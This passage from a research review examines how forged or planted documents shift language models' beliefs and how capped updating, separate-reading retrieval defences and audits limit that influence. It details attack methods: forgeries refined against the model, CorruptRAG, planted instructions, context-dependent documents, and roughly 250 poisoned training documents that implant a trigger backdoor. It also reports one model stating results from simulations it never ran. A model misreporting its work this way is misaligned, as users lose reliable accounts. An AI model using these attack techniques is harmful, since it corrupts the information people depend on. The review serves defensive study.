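Removing duplicates is only a partial defence. Carreau and colleagues point out that real datasets often contain genuine duplicates, and that an attacker can only delete observations, which is far harder to detect. The deleted observations need not stand out, since the sites deleted from the Meuse data were spread along the river and were not just the most obvious outliers.

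Both papers note that the calculation for choosing deletions that force a result can also serve as an audit. An analyst uses it to find how few deletions would change the result. The quickest version ranks observations once by their influence. Recomputing the ranking after each removal takes longer but finds more damaging combinations, because an observation's influence changes as the posterior moves. If an agent finds that removing seven of 919 records could reverse its decision, it should report that with the decision. It should also try removing whole sources, since one forger may be responsible for many records.

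An audit cannot restore missing data, but it can still give a warning after an attack. In the radon example, the attacked estimate was only 24 below the cost of the work, so the reversed decision would look fragile too. An attacker with a larger budget could hide this fragility by pushing the estimate further below that cost.

### What to cap

The best unit to cap is the controller, meaning whoever could have written, altered or chosen a group of items together. The limit of 1/π that a possible hoax puts on one page then applies to all of a controller's items combined, where π is the probability that the controller would supply exactly those items if the claim were false. Capping each item or website separately gives the same protection only if each has a different controller.

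An item can have more than one controller. For example, fifty pages by unconnected authors may all reach the agent through one search service. If the agent thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone has rigged the results to support the claim, those pages together should multiply its odds by at most 10,000. The agent therefore needs a cap for each author and a looser cap for the search service.

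People can also pass on a planted claim without being under anyone's control. A Cureus article, for example, cited a fake paper on bixonimania. The article's statement about the disease should share the fake paper's cap, but its own patient data should not, because they came from a different source.

To apply these caps, an agent has to know who can publish under a given name, how hard that name is to fake, and where each report got its claim. For selected evidence, it also needs to know how many items were available to choose from. Caps do little against deletion, where the agent instead needs a list of what ought to exist, such as a register of trials or a numbered series of records.

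If the agent cannot tell whether sources have the same controller and treats them all as one, three independent reports that should multiply its odds by 6.4 may multiply them by only 1.9. If it treats them as separate, a forger can gain more influence by registering more websites, because each one gets its own cap. A sensible compromise is to make unidentified sources share one cap, and to give a source its own cap only when its identity would be hard to fake.

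## How far does one planted document move a language model, and how should this be tested?

A statistician can write an updating rule that caps the influence of any single piece of evidence, but a language model's response to a document comes from its training, and we can only learn how strong that response is by measuring it. In most experiments from 2025 and 2026, one well-written forgery moved models a long way. These experiments provide less evidence about how far the models should have moved.

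### Forgeries that improve with editing

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MISBELIEF, a test built on 4,800 false claims. GPT-4.1 made the claims by distorting real news articles on eight subjects. Easy claims flatly contradict known facts, medium ones mix true context with invented details, and hard ones stay close to the article but change its conclusion. GPT-4.1 also forged the evidence. As planner, it drafted several items for each claim; as reviewer, it checked them for conflicts with common knowledge; and as refiner, it rewrote them to remove those conflicts. The model under test then read each claim with its evidence and rated the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

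The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama3-8B, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning. GPT-5's average ratings were typical:

| Claims | No evidence | First drafts | After one round of editing | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| Medium | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 3.65 |
| Hard | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

The first drafts made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical of the medium and hard claims, but one round of editing pushed its average rating of those claims past the midpoint of the scale. A tester who used only the first drafts would have called the model robust.

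The study's headline figure is a 93 per cent average rise in belief in the false claims. This is the relative increase in the rating, not the share of claims that the models came to believe, and it depends on how the scale is numbered. Qwen2.5-32B's average for hard claims rose from 1.90 to 3.69, an increase of 94 per cent, but on a scale from 0 to 4 the same answers would give an increase of 199 per cent. A clearer description is that the models moved from disbelief to somewhere around "unsure" or "probably true".

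A single refined forgery produced most of the effect, raising GPT-5's average rating by 85 per cent, compared with about 120 per cent for the full set. Each further item added less. Wan and colleagues also tested the models' advice by asking 800 questions such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?" with and without the forged evidence. GPT-5's advice changed on 29 per cent of them and Qwen2.5-72B's on 38 per cent, often from cautious to riskier. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of these changes.

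The models saw no honest documents about the claims, so all their evidence was planted, and only their background knowledge counted against it. Human experts also judged nearly 90 per cent of the forgeries credible. A reasonable reader with no other evidence would also have shifted towards believing the claims, but the study doesn't establish how far.

The proposed defence, Deceptive Intent Shielding, has another model read each item first and attach a note on what the item seems designed to make the reader believe. With GPT-4.1 writing the notes, GPT-5's rating of hard claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81. But GPT-4.1 had also written the forgeries, and with Qwen2.5-72B writing the notes, the rating fell only to 3.51. A larger worry is that the notes might lower belief in true claims just as much. Wan and colleagues measured the benefit on false claims. They show that a model can tell when an item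 is meant to support a claim, but honest evidence supports claims too.

### Newer models

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five newer models: GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The models used five news passages to forecast share prices and the outcomes of prediction-market questions. In the main experiment, the top passage was a fabricated article about an invented event, and the other four were genuine.

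When a model's original forecast pointed the opposite way from the fabricated article, the article reversed it 82 per cent of the time on share questions and 74 per cent on prediction-market questions. On share questions, the rate ranged from 75 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97 per cent for Grok 4.20. Many share forecasts were close to zero, so some would have changed sign even without the article. When Zhang and Stadie reran the forecasts without it, 17 per cent reversed.

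They also put an unused genuine article in the top position. It changed 22 per cent of share decisions, compared with 64 per cent for the fabricated one, so the models weren't just reacting to a new document. However, only the fabrications were written to bear on the exact question, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would treat a true report of an equally important event.

The models could not reliably identify fabrications when shown one passage at a time. They labelled 98 per cent of the fabricated articles as fabricated, but also 46 per cent of the genuine ones. This label therefore multiplies the odds of fabrication by only about 2.1. If one article in a hundred is fabricated, an article with this label is still 98 per cent likely to be genuine. Yet when Zhang and Stadie's prompt stated that exactly one of the five passages was fabricated, the models picked the right one 94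 per cent of the time. The models can evidently rank passages by how suspicious they look, but they lack a reliable threshold for labelling a single passage as fabricated.

A test that measured only average accuracy would have missed the attack, because accuracy was 48 per cent without the fabricated articles and 52 per cent with them, a difference within the noise. Accuracy fell from 50 to 15 per cent when the article pointed to the wrong outcome and rose from 46 to 86 per cent when it happened to point to the right one, so the forecasts became about as accurate as the forger's guesses.

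### Can the models do the arithmetic?

One possible explanation is that language models are bad at Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with two tasks. In ProteinWorld, a model has to identify which of eight invented protein classes a sample belongs to. It receives the prior, the results of up to six experiments and enough information to work out the probability of each result for each class, so its answer can be compared with the correct posterior. In the other task, Twenty Questions with animals, no outside source can supply the likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues asked the model for them and checked whether its posterior followed from its own numbers.

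Without reasoning, all five models did badly on both tasks. On average, their final probability for the right answer was more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments. Reasoning closed most of the gap. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, the reasoning models' posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma-4-31B did as well as the Bayesian agent. In Twenty Questions, it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

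A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but without a way to run code it reported results from simulations it had not run. When given access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian agent.

So a reasoning model with tools can apply Bayes' rule well when somebody supplies the likelihoods. But the model has to estimate for itself the probability that a document was planted, and better arithmetic won't correct a bad estimate. Reasoning may even make things worse. In MISBELIEF, after reading the refined forgeries, Qwen-turbo rated hard claims at 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without it. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models favour coherence with the text they are given over what they already know. This is plausible, but the comparison involves only one model.

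### Conflicting documents and their order

A model often reads honest documents alongside planted ones. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, gave models common health questions along with documents. Experts had labelled some of these documents helpful or harmful, and a language model had written others to mislead. Amirshahi (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, reports that across six models, helpful documents brought agreement with the medical consensus close to 100 per cent, while misleading documents written from scratch could bring it close to zero. Adding one helpful document to a set of misleading ones restored much of the accuracy.

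A second set of experiments in the same thesis covered scientific claims about COVID-19 and journalistic rumours. Five models often reversed their verdicts when the document's position was reversed. Such reversals can be reasonable, because a model that never changed its verdict would be ignoring the evidence. They are a fault when the model follows a document's position regardless of its credibility.

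The effect of order is easier to judge. If the order of the documents carries no information, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior in either order, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models a correct and an incorrect biomedical document. Swapping the two changed between 11 and 25 per cent of the answers, depending on the model. Every model was more accurate when the correct document came first, by 2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19 for Phi-4. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found smaller order effects in reasoning models than in general ones. A forged page at the top of the search results is therefore more likely to be read, and more likely to change the model's answer once read.

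A model's stated confidence understates how easily its answer can change. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) tested seven models on medical questions by changing the order of the evidence. All seven changed their answers more often than their confidence implied.

Models usually detect conflicts between documents (about 90 per cent of the time in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026)), but this doesn't make their forecasts cautious. When Zhang and Stadie added a second fabricated article arguing the opposite of the first, 83 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 expressed uncertainty about the direction of the forecast. The forecasts were almost twice as large as those made with no fabrication, although two opposing articles of similar strength should roughly cancel out.

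### An empirical influence curve

Each of these experiments measures one or two points on a curve that the theory describes in full, but testers could measure the whole curve for a language model.

Take a claim and ask the model for its probability, p₀. Then add one document and ask again, which gives p₁. The influence of the document is the change in log-odds:

log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − log[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

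When a Bayesian agent reads a document, its log odds on the claim change by the log of the likelihood ratio it gives the document. The tester plots this change against the document's face-value strength, which is the log of the likelihood ratio the document would deserve if it were known to be honest. The tester can set this strength by telling the model how often the source makes such a report when the claim is true and when it is false.

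A model that takes everything at face value produces a straight diagonal line. A model that behaves like Huber's test follows the diagonal at first and then levels off. If the curve rises and then falls back towards zero, the model discounts reports that are too good to be true, as the biweight does with distant readings. A flat line at zero means that the model ignores the document. The highest point matters most for security, because a forger will aim for it. Testers can easily miss that point, as MISBELIEF's first drafts show, so they should let an attacker revise each forgery against the model. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, call for evaluations that take the attacker's budget into account, and the number of revisions is a simple measure of that budget.

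A test has to measure the size of a model's updates as well as their direction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes using the correlation between a model's actual changes in log-odds and the changes its own likelihoods imply. This is a useful check on consistency, but a model would still get a correlation of 1 if all its updates were ten times too large.

Researchers can also delete a document from a larger set instead of adding one, as Hu and colleagues did with their rumour feeds. Across six models, deleting the most influential post overturned the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5 per cent of feeds on average, compared with 4.8 per cent when a random post was deleted. But if three posts make the same point, deleting any one of them may change nothing, even though the three together determine the answer. Adding documents one at a time to a small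 set avoids this problem.

### An empirical breakdown point

A second experiment varies the number of planted documents. The tester starts with, say, ten honest documents that lead the model to the right answer, replaces them one by one with forgeries, and records how often the model answers wrongly. The empirical breakdown point is the smallest planted share that makes the model wrong more than half the time.

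The number of forged documents and their share of the total need separate tests. One forgery among five documents, two among ten and four among twenty are all 20 per cent. If the model fails at about the same share whatever the total, it behaves like the median, and adding genuine documents protects it. If it fails at the same number, a forger can succeed with a fixed amount of work, however many genuine documents there are.

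Zhang and Stadie's results give two points on one such curve. On questions where the models had been confident of the opposite answer, one fabricated passage in five reversed 76 per cent of forecasts, and three in five reversed the same percentage, so the curve had apparently levelled off by the first forgery. But the genuine passages in these sets did not argue specifically for the other side. In a separate set of questions, forecasts followed the forger's article 86 per cent of the time when it appeared alone and 44 per cent when an opposing fabrication accompanied it. The effect therefore depends on the forged share of the documents that bear on the question, as with the early searches for bixonimania.

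The test should also use distinct forgeries in some runs and copies of a single forgery in others. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that paraphrased copies lost their effect faster than distinct documents did, so models already discount repetition to some extent.

### The same curves with true surprises

A model that never changes its answers would pass both tests, so the tester also has to repeat them with true reports that contradict the model's original answers, such as reports of events after its training ended.

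The test must use true reports that are as strong as the forgeries. A good model will respond more strongly to reports from sources that are hard to fake, and will combine the evidence from independent reports.

The table gives invented results for three models. The report is the one from the earlier example, which multiplies the odds by 9,000 if taken at face value. The reference column assumes a 1 per cent chance that an ordinary source is planted and a 0.01 per cent chance for a source that is hard to fake.

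| Test | Reference | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One forged report from an ordinary source: odds multiplied by | 88 | 3,000 | 1.3 | 60 |
| One true report from a source that is hard to fake: odds multiplied by | 4,500 | 3,000 | 1.3 | 1,500 |
| One honest source that does not carry the report: odds divided by | 9 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Planted reports among ten sources needed to make a false claim look likely, from even odds | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
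| True reports from ordinary sources needed to overturn a wrong belief held at 1,000 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 2 |

Model C is the best of the three. It updates a little less than the reference, and the well-sourced report moves it 25 times as far as the forgery does, measured by the change in odds. Model B resists forgeries best, hardly moving after one and withstanding five among ten documents, but it also needs 27 true reports to correct a mistake (last row). Model A learns quickly but gives the forgery and the well-sourced report exactly the same weight.

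The last two rows of the table assume that the documents' effects on the log-odds add together. Zhang and Stadie's flat curve suggests that real models don't always work this way, so testers should measure the breakdown point directly instead of calculating it from the effect of one document.

### What makes these tests hard

The reference column is the hardest part to obtain. ProteinWorld has a correct posterior because its designers invented the whole world. The check used in Twenty Questions needs no external ground truth, but it can't detect gullibility, because a model that treats a forged page as overwhelming proof and updates accordingly is still consistent.

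Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, judge updates against outcomes instead. They collected biological hypotheses whose truth is known from a held-out experiment, showed models up to 16 related results one at a time, and recorded each change in log-odds. They compared the size of these changes with how much more often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size, and a lower slope means they were too large. Every model had a slope below 1. The slope was 0.13 for Qwen3 without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times too large, and 0.89 for a version trained to give accurate probabilities. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between.

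The same method could work for planted evidence. If the tester plants forgeries at a known rate, the outcomes show how strong the evidence from each kind of report is in that collection. The tester also needs to give the model this rate, or the test will partly measure the model's estimate of how often the tester plants forgeries.

Igoe and colleagues point out that noise in a model's stated probabilities makes it look as if it overreacts more than it does. When Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events in separate chats, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half the cases for almost every model and rule they tested. Within a single chat, Gemma-4-31B broke them in one case out of 30. Asking for both probabilities in one chat is therefore more consistent, but the model can see its first answer and may stick to it. It seems best to try both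 methods, repeat each several times, and include runs in which the added document is irrelevant.

A model that never states a probability above 95 per cent can also appear to have a cap on the likelihood ratio, even if it has none. If it starts from even odds, its stated odds can rise by a factor of at most 19, whatever the document. The tester can detect this by repeating the test with different priors. A real cap on the likelihood ratio stays the same, whereas the apparent cap rises to about 19,000 when the model starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000.

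Finally, the probability a model states may not be the one that guides its actions. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models playing games with hidden information, including a form of poker. They trained linear predictors to read the hidden facts from the models' internal activity. In four of five tasks, these predictors were more accurate than what the models said when asked. The models didn't reliably act on either the decoded or the stated beliefs. Playing optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved their results in about 95 per cent of games.

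When the model acts as an agent, the tester should therefore also measure influence through its decisions. Suppose that acting on a false claim incurs a loss of 1 and failing to act on a true one incurs a loss of c. An agent that minimises its expected loss acts when its probability for the claim exceeds 1/(1 + c), so the tester can vary c and find where the model starts to act. If it starts once c passes 4, it is behaving as if the claim had a probability of 20 per cent. Doing this before and after the model reads the planted document gives a second influence curve. If the model's decisions change but its stated probability barely moves, the second curve better indicates the harm a forger could do.

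## Can a system that reads many documents cap the influence of each?

Many AI systems that search the web use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they fetch documents for a question, put them all into one prompt and have a language model answer from them. Nothing in this design limits the influence of a single document, and one forgery was often enough to change the answers of unprotected models. A system can limit each document's influence by having the model read the documents separately and combining the answers with a fixed rule.

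### Why reading everything together offers no guarantee

Under Bayes' rule, a planted document cannot change how much other, independent documents count. But when a language model reads several documents in one prompt, it processes each word in the context of earlier words, including those in other documents (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026, *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*). A planted document can therefore change how the model represents the honest documents after it.

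A forger can also openly exploit the fact that the model reads the documents together. An attack called CorruptRAG gets the model to treat the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest. Nine genuine documents that give the correct answer may then have very little influence, because the model can dismiss them all as old.

Dekel and colleagues stop the model from drawing on one document while it processes another. This made attacks less successful but lowered accuracy on clean documents until they briefly retrained the model. The answer still draws on all the documents at once, so this method doesn't cap the influence of each one. Having several models read the same documents and vote doesn't cap it either, as *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out, because every model has read the planted text.

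### Answering from each document alone

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, usually of one passage each, and has the model answer from each group alone, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. The model is to reply "I don't know" if a group contains nothing relevant.

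For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". A forger can exploit this by making all the planted answers identical. If the honest answers vary in wording, the planted one can win a vote on exact wording with a minority of the votes. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) calls this the "Consistent Minority Effect".

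RobustRAG has two ways of combining free text. The first extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a word within one answer doesn't increase its count. It then discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining ones, without seeing the passages again.

The second method builds the answer one token (roughly, one word) at a time. For each group, the model gives a probability for every possible next token. RobustRAG adds these probabilities across groups and chooses the token with the highest total. For long answers, if the two highest totals are too close, RobustRAG uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

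### How a certificate arises

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a given size can make the result worse than a stated level. Suppose ten passages, read separately, produce eight votes for answer A, one for B and one abstention. If an adversary replaces a passage that supports A with a forgery that supports B, A loses a vote and B gains one. After three replacements A still wins 5 to 4, but after four it loses 4 to 5. The vote for A is therefore certified against any three replacements, whatever the forgeries contain, because each can at most turn one vote for A into a vote for its strongest rival.

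RobustRAG's main certificates cover an adversary who adds passages, each of which pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage off the list. A is safe if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. In the example, four additions might push out the abstention, the passage supporting B and two of those supporting A, but A would still win by 6 to 4.

The keyword method needs a longer check. With ten answers and the settings for short questions, a keyword survives if at least two answers contain it. One planted passage cannot remove a word that two honest answers share, or introduce a word that no honest answer contains. It can only affect whether words that appear in exactly one honest answer survive. The certification procedure tries every combination of these words and records the worst final answer. If there are more than 15 such words, it certifies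 nothing. The protection is also weaker when few passages are relevant. If five or fewer produce an answer, the threshold falls to one and planted keywords survive.

In the word-by-word method, each passage can add at most 1 to a word's total, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If nine honest passages give "Everest" a total of 6.5 and "Fuji" 0.5, one forgery can raise "Fuji" to at most 1.5. The method can certify a short answer only if the leading word is far enough ahead at every step.

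Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each of several datasets, with ten passages from Google Search. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B with one planted passage, which contained either false information or an instruction to give a wrong answer.

| Questions and method | No attack | Planted instruction | Planted falsehood | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealtimeQA, all passages together | 61% | 1% | 9% | none |
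| RealtimeQA, keywords | 64% | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, word by word | 61% | 59% | 60% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, all passages together | 57% | 2% | 33% | none |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 56% | 55% | 55% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, word by word | 53% | 51% | 51% | 36% |

The certified accuracy of 34 per cent means the system answers at least that share of the questions correctly whatever one planted passage contains. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack must lie between 34 and 64 per cent. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was much closer to ordinary accuracy (69 to 71 per cent against 78 to 81 per cent), so much of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of combining free text.

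Calculating certified accuracy requires genuine passages and known correct answers, so the metric describes performance on a test set. A user of the live system cannot check whether a particular answer is certified.

### Giving more weight to reliable documents

RobustRAG treats all passages equally, but *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also uses their rank in the search results. The system first answers from each document alone. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system picks the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads the chosen documents together.

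If the contradiction checker never errs and fewer than half the documents are planted, this procedure selects exactly the ones that weren't planted. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the probability of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted and the checker's error rates are low enough. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, which may not hold if one forger writes several documents designed to cause the same error.

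In tests with Mistral-7B, ten documents and a planted instruction, the accuracy on Natural Questions was:

| Method | No attack | Top result planted | Tenth result planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All documents together | 56% | 40% | 14% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 46% | 44% | 44% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 60% | 55% | 58% |

Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant documents in RealtimeQA with relevant ones, then tested ReliabilityRAG and RobustRAG with four of ten documents planted. ReliabilityRAG's accuracy was about 52 per cent and RobustRAG's about 26 per cent.

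For longer lists, the system draws 20 random samples of two documents each and looks for the largest consistent set of samples. Each document is 10 per cent less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. In a worked example, planted documents have a tenth of the total weight, so the probability that a sample is clean, meaning it contains no planted documents, is 0.9², or 81 per cent. The probability that at least half of the 20 samples are clean is then at least 97.86 per cent.

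This example understates the risk of an attack on the top result. In a list of 50, that result has about a tenth of the weight, yet when Shen and colleagues planted an instruction there, the planted document ended up in the selected set 61 per cent of the time. Many of the other results were irrelevant, and removing them left the top one with a much larger share of the weight. A planted document in 25th place was selected 12 per cent of the time, and one in last place 0.8 per cent.

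Researchers disagree about whether rank deserves this trust. Shen and colleagues argue that the top positions are hard to capture because engineers have spent decades making search engines resistant to manipulation. Xiang and colleagues don't treat rank as reliable, because attackers can manipulate it. Rank probably helps most on popular subjects, where a forger's pages must compete with many genuine ones.

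ReliabilityRAG also gives up part of the protection of isolation, because the model reads the selected documents together in the final step. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a document could instruct the model to answer correctly when it reads that document alone and incorrectly otherwise. Such a document would pass the check and then have unlimited influence. RobustRAG's keyword method is not vulnerable to this attack when each passage has its own group, because the model never sees two passages at once.

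Random sampling can also protect an agent's stored memories, which an adversary may keep adding to. Sharma's system retrieves 20 memories, answers from a random five of them, repeats this five times and takes the majority answer. If one of the 20 is planted, each draw has a 25 per cent chance of including it, and the chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4 per cent. That is the certified limit on the attack's success rate, and the observed rate was 8 per cent in 450 trials.

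### A certificate for the representation

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids asking the model for many separate answers. The system retrieves eight documents, forms all 56 sets of three and turns each set into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the smallest ball centred on one of these vectors that contains more than half of them. The model answers from a weighted average of the three documents whose vector is at the centre.

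The method needs a majority of the sets to be clean. With eight documents and 56 sets, one planted document leaves 35 clean sets, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers only one planted document, whereas a vote among the eight single documents could tolerate three. Grouping documents makes the system more fragile because one planted document contaminates every set that contains it.

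The certificate limits the angle by which planted documents can turn the combined vector, but it doesn't establish that the answer stays correct. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under one attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which seems too loose to guarantee much about the answer.

The practical results are mixed. With Mistral-7B and one planted document, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer to 1 per cent of questions from Natural Questions, compared with 9 per cent for RobustRAG and 46 per cent for an undefended system. Its accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with RobustRAG's 66 per cent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer less often than RobustRAG (3 compared with 24 per cent) but also gave the right answer less often (37 compared with 56 per cent). With Vicuna-7B, it beat RobustRAG on both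 measures in all three datasets.

### What separation costs

Suppose someone asks where the director of a film was born. One page names the director and another gives the director's birthplace. A model that reads each page separately will answer "I don't know" both times, so a single forged page that directly states a false birthplace will cast the only vote and determine the answer.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of accuracy with no attack present. Across three models, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 71–76 per cent to 55–57 per cent. On Natural Questions, where most questions need only one fact, accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points. Tan and colleagues found a similar loss on HotpotQA with Vicuna-7B but none with Mistral-7B. Larger groups can help if the right pages end up in the same group, but they leave fewer votes. Xiang and colleagues suggest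 splitting questions that need several facts into simpler ones and defending each separately, but have not tested this.

Long answers also lose context, because a list of keywords doesn't preserve how facts relate to each other. Shen and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write short biographies and another model score them out of 100. Biographies written with RobustRAG's keyword method scored 56, while those written with ReliabilityRAG and those written by reading all the documents together both scored 73.

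Separate reading also takes more computation. Xiang and colleagues found that responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with an ordinary system, and Quan and colleagues found RobustRAG about six times slower on Natural Questions. ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds on a typical question with ten documents, compared with 0.17 seconds for the ordinary system. These delays seem acceptable for most research questions.

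The most serious limit is the need for an honest majority. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of ten passages are planted, and in practice far fewer may be enough to defeat it, because only passages with relevant information produce votes. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer in 26 per cent of the retrieved documents for RealtimeQA and 31 per cent for Natural Questions. If three of ten passages support the right answer and the rest are irrelevant, three forgeries that give the same wrong answer produce a tie. Each copy of a forgery would also get its own vote, unless the system counts votes by source or controller instead of by page.

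Some defences instead look for suspicious groups of similar documents. They have the opposite weakness. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that a few planted documents may leave too faint a pattern to detect, and that genuine documents that agree closely can look like a coordinated attack.

### Votes, medians and clipped ratios

For a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is the median of the answers when yes counts as 1 and no as 0, so it has the same breakdown point of one half. Quan and colleagues use a median more directly, in a system that represents each document's effect on a model as a vector. The system clips unusually long vectors, finds the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them) and discards documents that lie too far from the consensus. When one document in ten was planted, attacks succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time. Replacing the median with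 a mean weakened the defence more than any other change. The guarantee holds only if the vectors of forged documents lie apart from those of honest ones, whereas a vote's certificate makes no assumption about what forgeries look like.

Unlike a vote, Huber's clipped likelihood ratio lets stronger evidence count for more until it reaches the cap. As the cap gets tighter, the test becomes more like a vote, because almost every ratio reaches the cap and only its direction matters. RobustRAG's word-by-word method lies between the two, since a passage that makes a word 60 per cent probable adds 0.6 to that word's total.

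A vote can also go wrong if silence isn't counted. If three of ten sources carry the earlier report worth 9,000 to 1, and the other seven count as abstentions, the claim wins unanimously. The clipped test with ε at 1 per cent counts each silence as evidence against the claim. Starting from even odds, it gives final odds of about 7 to 1 against.

The guarantees also differ. Huber's test limits the agent's overall error rate, while a vote's certificate applies to one set of documents. The certificate ensures only that the permitted forgeries cannot change the winner, which may already have been wrong. A vote of 8 to 1 also does not mean odds of 8 to 1, because the count does not reflect the prior or the accuracy of the sources.

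An agent that needs probabilities could combine the two approaches. The model would estimate a likelihood ratio from each document alone, and the agent would clip the ratios and multiply them. This would cap each document's influence whatever it contained, and a source that doesn't mention a claim could count as evidence against it. None of the defences above does this, and the resulting probabilities would be only as good as the model's estimates of the ratios.

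## Can training cap the influence of each training example?

A language model also picks up beliefs during training, before it reads any document for a particular question. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make a huge collection of example texts more probable. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can plant documents. Developers can limit how much each example changes the weights, but existing guarantees cover only a handful of planted documents, and a few hundred can do harm.

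### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to do this, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

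Fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, showed the same pattern. Raising the number of honest examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many planted ones Souly and colleagues needed. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs with a different planted behaviour. No model learned it reliably from fewer than 750 planted examples, even when these made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of planted examples needed therefore varies a good deal between behaviours, but in both studies their number mattered more than their share of the data.

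Further training on clean text can weaken planted behaviour, as it slowly did in one set of experiments by Souly and colleagues. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that planted behaviour can survive the clean training that turns a pretrained model into an agent, and that the effect grows with model size.

Theory does not yet explain these results. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives how damage grows with the share of planted data in a simplified model. The growth rate differs between regimes, and the paper leaves open how the model relates to real language models.

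### Why a tiny share is little comfort

Genuine data dilute a forgery when the agent computes a single average. A language model learns something more like a separate estimate for every context, because it predicts each word from the words before it. If a phrase appears only in planted documents, the contamination fraction is 100 per cent for the model's estimate of what follows that phrase, as it was for the early searches for bixonimania.

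This explanation is an inference from robust statistics, not a finding of Souly and colleagues. It fits their observation that phrases resembling the trigger rarely set off the behaviour, but it doesn't explain why 100 documents failed. The model presumably also needs a minimum amount of repetition.

The same reasoning applies to rare topics, where planted pages can easily outnumber honest ones. It also suggests that the threat is more limited for subjects that millions of honest pages cover. The trigger experiments do not show that 250 documents could change a model's beliefs about such a subject.

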